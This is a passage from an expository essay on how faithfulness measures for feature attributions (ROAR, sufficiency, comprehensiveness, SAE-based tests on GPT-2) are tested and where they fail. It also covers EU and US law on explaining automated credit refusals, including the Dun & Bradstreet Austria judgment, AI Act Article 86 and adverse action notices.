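Other remedies keep the original model. "Soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses for text, hide parts of the input at random. A word with an importance of 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of staying in the sufficiency test and a 10 percent chance in the comprehensiveness test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such tests can be unfair to methods that spread their scores differently. Suppose one attribution gives all 20 words in a sentence an importance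 of 0.9, while another gives 0.9 to two words and 0.1 to the rest. The sufficiency test keeps an average of 18 words for the first and 3.6 for the second, so the first will probably look more sufficient even though it ranks all the words equally. The 2026 paper corrects the scores for the amount of information each method is expected to lose.

No correction determines what should replace the missing part of the input. In medical images, it is unclear which replacement values are neutral (*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, 2025). A black patch in a scan might look like healthy tissue or like a disease.

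### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network retrained in ROAR is not the network that the attributions describe. But they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information.

The second possibility matters for lenders. The earlier model uses postcode but not income, so a faithful attribution credits only postcode. Because the two are perfectly correlated, if the lender removes postcode and retrains, the new model can use income to make exactly the same decisions. Accuracy does not fall, so ROAR gives the faithful attribution no credit. Hooker and colleagues expect to detect such duplicates from a sudden fall in accuracy once all of them are removed, but this would not show which one the original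 model used.

Their own demonstration of ROAR has a similar weakness. They created data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the outcome. All 16 also contained shared noise. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they said made a bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the informative features began to disappear. But the original model could have used the 12 features as suppressors, to cancel the noise in the other four. If it did, the early fall correctly reflected its reliance on them, and retraining hid that reliance by letting a new model cancel the noise in another way.

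Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an explanation containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that identifies exactly what the model uses. In a lending version of their counterexample, default depends only on arrears. Half of lenders' models use arrears, and the other half use whether the application number is odd, which is irrelevant to default. A faithful explanation names whichever feature the model uses. For the second group, removing the application number leaves arrears in the data, so a retrained model still predicts default perfectly. An explanation that always names arrears, whatever the model uses, gets the better score because removing arrears always leaves the retrained model unable to predict default.

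They also looked for this problem in real image networks. They blurred attribution maps with a standard filter that had no access to the network or the image, so it could not add information about either. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its maps improved their ROAR results.

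Blurring can make a map more accurate by removing noise, even though it adds no information about the network. Comparing two random rankings is a clearer test of ROAR, because neither ranking uses the network at all. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, either as randomly scattered pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks were right 71 percent of the time with scattered pixels missing and 28 percent with a rectangle missing, so by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a much better explanation.

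This bias could explain some of the original results. Hooker and colleagues observed that their two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely across the image. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. They recommend reporting smoothness alongside ROAR results rather than abandoning ROAR. But ROAR is an unsound test of whether an attribution is true of a particular model, because it measures what the removed pixels reveal about the correct label.

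### Tests with a known answer

Some tests avoid these difficulties because they are set up so that at least part of the correct explanation is known in advance. Lyu and colleagues describe one that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, which changes its predictions, and computes the explanations again. A method whose explanations barely change cannot be describing what the network learned. An edge-finding filter would fail, for example, because its output depends only on the picture. In another version, the tester randomizes the labels in the data, which should also change the explanations.

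Passing this test is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless numbers would also give different results after the weights were randomized. Lyu and colleagues therefore consider such tests able to disprove faithfulness but not to prove it.

In 2022, Bastings and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues separately developed a more demanding test for language models, following earlier work on images. They planted a shortcut in the training data and checked whether explanations found it. Take a set of movie reviews:

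1. Assign the labels "positive" and "negative" at random, so that nothing in the original text predicts them.
2. In the reviews now labeled positive, change every article to "the". In the others, change every article to "a".
3. Train a model. If it does better than chance on new reviews prepared the same way, it must be using the articles.
4. Compute attributions for a model that gets every review right, and measure how well they pick out the articles.

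A test can establish which words a model uses without establishing how much credit each should get. If a review contains "the" five times and any one instance is enough for the model's prediction, removing a single instance changes nothing, so a method that removes one word at a time would correctly give each instance zero credit. The model might also treat "the" as a sign of a positive review and call everything else negative. Then "a" would have no effect, and zero would be correct for it too. A test that counts these zeros as failures assumes a particular definition of credit.

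A planted shortcut is also simpler than most of what models learn. Tests on models that people can read share this limitation. With a small decision tree, for example, the tester can compare the attribution with the tree itself. A method that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable on a model with several hundred trees, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will be.

Lyu and colleagues also recommend measuring whether an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict the model's decisions on new inputs. But the explanation can give away the answer. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, an explanation containing "not" is a strong hint that the model chose "contradiction", whatever led to that choice. To avoid this, Pruthi and colleagues give the observer explanations only while it is learning, then ask it to predict new decisions without them.

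### Interventions inside a language model

Recent work applies attributions to quantities inside a language model and checks them by changing those quantities directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports such a test on GPT-2 Small, an old and fairly small model. The test uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of internal features, most of them inactive at any moment. Of the 32,768 features, 116 passed a filter for being active often enough and useful for judging the sentiment of movie reviews.

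In one study, researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from GPT-2's internal features. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. The researchers used SHAP to explain the probes' predictions, then increased each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how much GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

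| Rank correlation between SHAP and the measured effects | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (size of the effect) | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Direction (effect with its sign) | −0.05 | −0.16 |

The correlations for importance are modest, and those for direction are not distinguishable from zero. For the neural network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80). Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they identify what affects the language model.

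The SHAP attributions explain the probes, but the interventions measure GPT-2, so these results do not show that SHAP was unfaithful to the probes. SHAP is exact for the linear probe, so the disagreement must come from somewhere else, such as a difference between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses.

Averaging is another likely cause of the result for direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's attribution over 2,000 sentences. With a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference is largely due to chance, and so is the sign of the average attribution. The probe's weights, whose signs don't depend on this difference, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

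Attributions for single sentences are closer to what a refused applicant receives. Among features active in a sentence, SHAP's attributions also correlated only weakly with the effect of switching each feature off. The correlations were 0.20 for importance and 0.14 for direction with the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 with the neural network probe, although the mismatch between the probe and GPT-2 still affects them.

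Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 sentence pairs by editing sentences in ways that should change the sentiment, either deleting the only emotional word or adding an emotional clause. They then measured how often SHAP ranked an internal feature that had changed above one that had not, where guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

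### Testing the measures

When measures of faithfulness disagree, one can ask which of them recognizes a faithful explanation. Chan and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2022, called diagnosticity:

Diagnosticity = P(the measure prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Testing a measure of faithfulness is difficult because researchers must know which of two explanations of the same prediction is more faithful without already having a reliable measure. Chan and colleagues used random explanations as the unfaithful ones. Lyu and colleagues observe that for the faithful ones, researchers usually rely on their own method or a popular one. This assumes part of what the test should establish. Distinguishing faithful explanations from random ones is also a low standard, since a measure could do it reliably and still be unable to choose between SHAP and LIME.

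*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations in words and edits the model to control which facts its answers depend on. In its example, a model uses the fact that Rihanna is a singer to answer correctly that she is not a researcher, so a faithful explanation should give that reason. Editing the facts a model relies on is a better way to establish which explanation is faithful than trusting a popular explanation method, provided the edit changes the model as intended.

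Other researchers have compared the measures with one another. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for saliency maps and concluded that they do not all capture the same thing. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

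### Wrong measures or different claims?

Shanklin and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features, which gives a score of 20 to an input that has all four. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale, and compute infidelity over single removals only.

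| Attribution | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution highest. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its two top-ranked features produce a score of only 1 by themselves. The model has no obvious oddities, since adding a feature never lowers its score, and the figures have no measurement error because they are calculated exactly.

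Shanklin and colleagues show that eight common measures share one form:

Faithfulness = A[ ℓ(x, x′) ]

The tester chooses the altered inputs x′, a rule ℓ for judging the model's response to each, and a way A of combining the judgments, usually an average. Comprehensiveness removes features once, while the deletion test removes them in a series of steps, and both count a fall in the score as a success. Sufficiency alters the features outside the rationale and counts it as a success if the score does not fall much. ROAR does not fit this form because it retrains the model.

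They consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. Researchers might mean different things by faithfulness, they might be measuring the same thing with different errors, or, as they think more likely, they might share an incomplete requirement and complete it in different ways. All eight measures compare an explanation with the model's own scores, so they share a standard of accuracy. But an explanation can be checked for accuracy only if it makes a definite claim, and often it doesn't. The word "arrears" in a refusal letter could mean that the refusal depended on arrears or that arrears were enough for a refusal. On this view, a developer should choose the measure that fits what readers will take the explanation to claim. Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to American refusal notices.

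This is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which correctly measure different things about the OR and AND lenders. It also holds for infidelity, where the choice of alterations determines which attribution scores best. It does not hold when ROAR scores a random rectangle above random scattered pixels, because no interpretation of those two rankings makes the rectangle more accurate about the network. Faithfulness correlation is acceptable for a claim about relative importance but wrong for a claim about amounts, since adding 100 points to every feature does not change the score.

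The gray pixels that replace the originals in a deletion test are harder to classify. The test correctly measures how the network responds to gray pixels, but most readers want to know whether the original pixels mattered in an ordinary picture. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement could be part of the claim or a source of error, depending on the setting.

A measure can therefore be wrong only relative to a claim. Once the claim is fixed, researchers can test the measure on an explanation that makes the claim falsely and check that it scores low. Lyu and colleagues similarly advise researchers to define faithfulness before they run an evaluation. Otherwise a lender could pick whichever measure gives it the best score. If the OR lender and the AND lender sent the same letter naming arrears, the OR lender could report a perfect score for sufficiency and the AND lender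 could report one for comprehensiveness.

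## What European law requires of an explanation

If a measure of faithfulness can be wrong only relative to a claim, someone has to decide what an explanation should claim. Legislators and judges have partly done so for automated decisions about people. In the European Union, most of the law comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, which began when a phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month. The AI Act has since added a separate right to explanation.

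### The GDPR's provisions

The GDPR gives rights to the person the data is about and places duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. Three of its provisions require controllers to give people information about automated decisions.

| Provision | When the controller owes the information |
|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When it collects data from the person |
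| Article 14(2)(g) | When it obtains the data from another source |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks for access to their data |

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use the same wording. The controller must disclose that it makes decisions automatically and, at least for the decisions that Article 22 covers, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must also describe the significance of the processing and its envisaged consequences for the person. A lender must give the Article 13 information when the applicant fills in the form, before it makes a decision. Article 15 lets the applicant ask for the information again after a refusal.

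Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

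A right to an explanation appears only in recital 71. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but do not create rights by themselves. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Its safeguards include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but the binding list of safeguards in Article 22 does not include that right.

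Whether the provisions apply also depends on how much people are involved in the decision. If a loan officer really makes the decision and only consults the model's score, Article 22 does not apply, and the lender may not have to describe the logic either.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Legal scholars soon disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that it did not. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. Before a decision, only a general explanation is possible. A lender can tell applicants that it considers payment history and credit use, but it cannot explain a refusal it has not yet made.

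Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people a limited right to be informed about the system, but no right to the reasons for a particular decision. Legislators had considered including explanation among the binding safeguards, but put it only in a recital. Wachter and colleagues also argued that controllers must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they make a decision, so it can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, and the phrase "envisaged consequences" suggests that it also concerns the future.

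Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that information about the logic is an explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that "meaningful" should be judged from the recipient's point of view, usually that of someone without technical training, and that the information should at least help that person exercise their legal rights. They also doubted that general and specific explanations can be neatly separated, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can infer why it reached its decision.

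This last point is true of the lender's model f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab. Applicants who know the formula, the cutoff and their own records can calculate their scores and see why the lender refused them. But hardly anyone could do this with several hundred decision trees. An accurate and complete description of such a model can still leave applicants with no idea why they were refused, so it matters whether the law also entitles them to an explanation of the result.

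### SCHUFA and decisions based on someone else's score

The Court of Justice first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only the banks made decisions.

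In its judgment of December 7, 2023, the Court held that calculating such a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's summary in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), this applies when the third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. (An advocate general gives the Court an independent opinion before the judges decide a case.) Had the Court held otherwise, the applicant could have been left with nobody to ask, because the agency would have had no duty to explain and the bank would usually not have known how the agency calculated the score.

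Suppose a lender's model uses an agency's score as a feature, and an attribution gives that score 3 of a refused applicant's 4 points. The attribution may be perfectly faithful to the lender's model without showing most of the reasons for the refusal, which are in the agency's model. After SCHUFA, the applicant can ask the agency for those reasons if the lender relied heavily enough on the score.

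In SCHUFA, the Court did not say how detailed the information had to be. It had paused a case from Vienna while it decided SCHUFA, and when it then asked the Austrian judges whether they still needed an answer, they said yes.

### The refused phone contract

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused to enter into or extend a contract with a woman whom the Court of Justice calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), according to which she could not be trusted to pay 10 euros a month.

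CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B appealed, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had infringed Article 15. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain sociodemographic data about her equally, but she could not tell from this how it had arrived at the score.

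That ruling became final, but D&B gave CK no further information. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged that decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which then had to determine what information D&B had to give her.

The Vienna court found clear signs that D&B's information was false. The score and other details D&B had sent CK indicated very good credit, but in its actual profiling the company had rated her not creditworthy. If the court was right, D&B's explanation described a different assessment from the one that led to her losing the contract.

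An expert appointed by the court concluded that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data that D&B had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the formula assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information. D&B would have had to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour describes this as full information on at least 25 comparable people. The list would have worked like a fidelity test, because if the disclosed formula had failed to reproduce the scores, CK would have known that D&B had used another one. A match would have been weaker evidence, since two different formulas can produce the same scores for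 25 people and different scores for someone else.

### The "procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice began with the words of Article 15, which differ between the EU's languages. The Dutch, Portuguese and Romanian versions call for useful or relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish versions stress its importance. The English "meaningful" and the German "aussagekräftig" can mean either understandable or worth having. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that can be translated as "procedure" and "principles".

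The Court gave more weight to the purpose of Article 15. People who face an automated decision have the right to express their views and contest it, but they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. Citing recital 71, the Court held that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". This right covers both how the mechanism works and why it produced its result, so Selbst and Powles were closer to the outcome than Wachter and colleagues. Under the ruling, a person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using their personal data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.

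The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. So under paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the process is enough on its own. The expert's list might therefore have given CK much accurate information without giving her an adequate explanation. But since the objection is to complexity, a traditional scorecard with a few rows of points might well be intelligible enough if the lender explained how to read it.

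A controller cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. According to paragraph 61, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used. For profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result (paragraph 62).

The Court dealt separately with the contradiction in D&B's information. If D&B had failed to give CK the profile it had sent to the phone company, she could obtain it through her right of access to her personal data. D&B also had to explain how it had reached the actual profiling result. The meaningful information it owed her would include why that result differed from the favorable one, which D&B attributed to "equal weighting". The judges left it to the Vienna court to establish whether the two results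 differed.

Richard de la Tour had proposed a more demanding test. He thought the information should be complete enough for people to verify it and to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result. He also wanted controllers to describe how they had weighted the criteria, but agreed that they need not disclose algorithms only experts could understand. He suggested that anonymous examples of similar cases could help people understand their own.

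The Court of Justice repeated the Advocate General's conclusion that there is a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not repeat his passage about a causal link. The Vienna court had expressly asked whether people must be able to tell if the information is accurate. The Court answered that the explanation must describe what the controller actually did, but it did not list what CK would need to check this. People can verify their personal data because another part of Article 15 entitles them to see it, but it is less clear whether they can also verify the explanation.

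### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. Trade secrets and other people's privacy can limit the right of access, but a country cannot decide in advance that they always override it.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must instead give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, but the person should receive at least some information.

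Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because an explanation that an ordinary person can understand would rarely reveal an algorithm. The procedure may be more useful for checking whether an explanation is true. The GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks. Unlike the applicant, an authority with access to the lender's model could change an entry in the applicant's record, run the model again and compare the output with the letter.

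### From "actually applied" to "only the causes"

Fiddler Labs links legal compliance to its ideal that attributions name all and only the causes of a prediction. The phrase "actually applied" is the strongest support for this in the judgment, because it requires the explanation to be true of the system that made the decision. An explanation that CK found convincing would not have been enough if D&B had used a different procedure. The same reasoning counts against explaining a refusal with a substitute model that produces the same decision in a different way.

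It also counts against crediting features that the model ignores. If a lender's model uses postcode but not income, conditional Shapley values can still give income some of the credit. An applicant given those values as the reasons for a refusal would be misled about which personal data the lender had used, which paragraph 61 is meant to prevent.

But data that a lender used may have made no difference to the result. In the earlier example, an applicant with a bankruptcy and arrears wanted a small loan from a lender that counts arrears only when the loan is large. The arrears did not cause the refusal, so a list of causes alone would omit them, but the lender's procedure does take them into account. Under paragraph 61, the lender should probably mention them, perhaps by writing that it considers arrears but that they did not affect this decision.

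The requirement to name all the causes has even less support, because the explanation must be concise. If a model has hundreds of features and most of them moved the score slightly, a complete list would be accurate but hard to use. Conciseness is in some tension with the controller's duty to let people understand which of their data it used. The judgment contains no guidance on how to resolve that tension for a very large model. A short account of the main reasons, with a plain list of the types of data used, would be a sensible compromise.

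Paragraph 62 is the part of the judgment that looks most like an intervention on a model. The lender can change an entry and run the model again to see whether different data would have changed the result. Suppose the lender refuses applicants who score above 1.5, and an applicant with both a missed payment and heavy credit use scores 4. The table compares four explanations the lender could send. The first assumes that the model consists of several hundred trees that give the same scores as the formula.

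| Explanation | True of the procedure applied? | Concise and intelligible? | Shows what would have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the trees in the model | Yes | No | Only after a long calculation |
| Missed payment 2.5, heavy credit use 1.5 | Yes, compared with a clean record | Yes, if the lender explains the comparison | No |
| An attribution that credits income, which the model ignores | No | Yes | No |
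| "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you. With lower credit use alone, we would not." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last explanation fits the judgment best, and it is not a feature attribution. The Shapley values in the second row are accurate, but they explain only the score and leave out the cutoff, which was also part of the procedure applied to the applicant.

Paragraph 62 allows this kind of explanation but does not require it. The Vienna court "could, inter alia," find it sufficient, which leaves room for other approaches. The paragraph also concerns changes in the data, which can differ from changes in a person's life. In Beckers's savings example, the income needed for approval is higher if only the income entry changes than if the applicant gets a real raise, because a raise would also increase their savings. The higher figure fits the explanation described in paragraph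 62, but an applicant planning what to do next needs the lower one.

It is also unclear how specific to the applicant the explanation has to be. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Richard de la Tour quotes, recommend telling people about the factors in a decision and their weight "on an aggregate level". This is a global explanation, which may not match the reasons for a particular refusal. A lender that sent only aggregate weights would describe its system correctly but would hardly explain the result, which the judgment also requires.

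The law therefore supports part of the argument for naming only the causes. An explanation must describe the procedure accurately, and it should not present unused data as reasons for the decision. The Court did not prescribe a method, a definition of cause or a way of dividing credit among features. A lender could comply without using attributions, and an attribution that named every cause and nothing else could still fail to comply if the applicant could not understand it.

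### When the explainer and the applicant have opposed interests

Even a true explanation may be one of many the lender could have chosen. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes post-hoc explanations a poor way to meet legal duties. They distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available. A lender explaining a refusal may prefer one that discourages complaints, while the applicant wants grounds for contesting the decision.

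The conflict matters more because a decision can have more than one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods give different results for the same prediction, that someone must choose each method's settings, and that there is usually no agreed standard for which result is right. The lender chooses the model, the method and the settings, and the applicant sees only the outcome. In the running example, the missed payment gets either 2.5 points or nothing, depending on the reference applicant, and both calculations are correct. A provider could also manipulate an explanation to hide what its model does.

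Giving an outside examiner access to the model would help, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that the examiner would then need the explanations. Someone who wants to know whether a model discriminates can test its decisions directly. They conclude that lawmakers should be clearer about what they want explanations to achieve, because other measures might achieve it better.

Their criticism is convincing for attributions sent to applicants without any statement of what the numbers mean. It is weaker for the kind of explanation in paragraph 62, because an authority with access to the model can check whether the lender would have approved the same record without the missed payment. The lender does still choose which changes to report. If it refuses only people who have both arrears and a bankruptcy, clearing either one would have led to approval, but the lender could truthfully mention only the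 one that is harder to clear. The judgment does not limit this choice by requiring lenders to report the smallest changes that would have been enough, or to answer applicants' questions about particular entries.

Direct testing cannot fully replace individual explanations. An audit can show that a model treats groups of applicants fairly on average, but an applicant cannot learn from it that the lender refused her because she was wrongly recorded as having missed a payment.

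### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains its own right to explanation in Article 86. It applies when a deployer (an organization that uses an AI system) bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

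Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. A loan officer who refuses an applicant on the basis of a model's output would have to explain the model's role. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source for fully automated refusals. The phrase "main elements" suggests an explanation need not include every cause.

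Most of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) came into force and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. One reason given for the delay was that technical standards were late.

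The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, so it does not apply to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The regulation's amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95, leaving the wording of Article 86 unchanged. Article 86 therefore still applies from the general starting date of August 2, 2026.

Applicants may have to wait for an explanation, however, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not yet apply to credit scoring. A lender could argue that Article 86 therefore covers no credit systems until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring to a list in an annex, and that the list was not postponed.

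Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it applies the AI Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before December 2, 2027 only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterward. Operators include deployers such as lenders. Read literally, this exempts a lender from Article 86 if its scoring system was in use before that date, until the design changes significantly. The exemption covers every credit-scoring system in use today. Public authorities must instead comply by August 2, 2030.

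The article exempts operators from the regulation as a whole, with only a few exceptions, and Article 86 is not one of them. A narrower reading can be argued for from the recital on this exemption. The stated purpose there is to give providers enough time, and the topics covered are design, certification and the sale of further units of the same model. None of these is a reason for refusing to explain a decision to the person it affects. Still, the GDPR is for now a much safer basis for a refused applicant who wants an explanation.

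### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have adopted the part on AI as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 but are still working on the part on data protection.

The Commission proposed replacing the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. Controllers may currently automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, but critics can object that automation is never necessary if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal would also rule out this objection.

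The Council's negotiators kept more of the existing article. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The clarification about contracts was back by June 2026, in the draft text attached to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). It would let a lender automate a decision even if an employee could have made it, but the lender should choose the least intrusive automated method if several worked equally well.

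This would probably increase the number of lawful automated refusals. It would not by itself reduce the right to an explanation, because that right applies to automated decisions whether or not a person could have made them. Applicants could still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

The proposed change to access requests could matter more to someone who wants an explanation. Controllers can already refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge a fee for them. The Commission wanted to treat using the right of access for purposes other than protecting one's data as abuse. It also wanted to lighten controllers' burden of proof and classify overly broad requests as excessive. A lender might have used such a rule against an applicant whose aim was to challenge a loan refusal.

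The June draft from the Council of the EU is narrower. The controller would have to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, for example by showing that they offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. Repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive. The draft also mentions requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure. This should not cover an applicant who wants an explanation to prepare an honest legal challenge, although a lender might argue otherwise.

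A smaller change in the draft would exempt some controllers from informing people when collecting their data. The exemption is meant for relationships such as that between a craftsman and a client, where the controller handles little data and the risk is low. A lender that scores applicants would be unlikely to qualify, and people could still ask for the information under Article 15.

The member states did not adopt the June draft. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a trade association that supported the delay, reports that the Council took the item off its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The wording on automated decisions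 and access requests may differ from the June draft after four more months of negotiation.

The October agreement is only a negotiating position. Parliament had not adopted its own by late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), but is expected to do so in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Any part of the text could change before the two institutions agree. Until then, Articles 15 and 22 remain in force unchanged, and lenders still owe applicants the explanation that the Court described in 2025.

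## Reasons for refusing credit under United States law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, decades before the GDPR. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to ban credit discrimination by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added other grounds, including race, religion and age, and required creditors to explain their refusals. The statement of reasons is called an adverse action notice. A creditor must also give one when it closes an account, makes its terms worse or declines to raise a credit limit.

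The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules under the act, describes two purposes of the notice in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The first is to prevent discrimination, since creditors who must explain their decisions find it harder to discriminate. The second is to educate applicants, who can try to improve their credit or correct a mistake in the record if they know the reasons. A false notice would defeat both purposes, because a lender could conceal a forbidden reason by giving a lawful one, and the applicant would work on the wrong problem.

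### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender's reasons to be specific and include the principal ones. The lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it may either give the reasons or explain how to ask for them.

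Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored", and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with credit.

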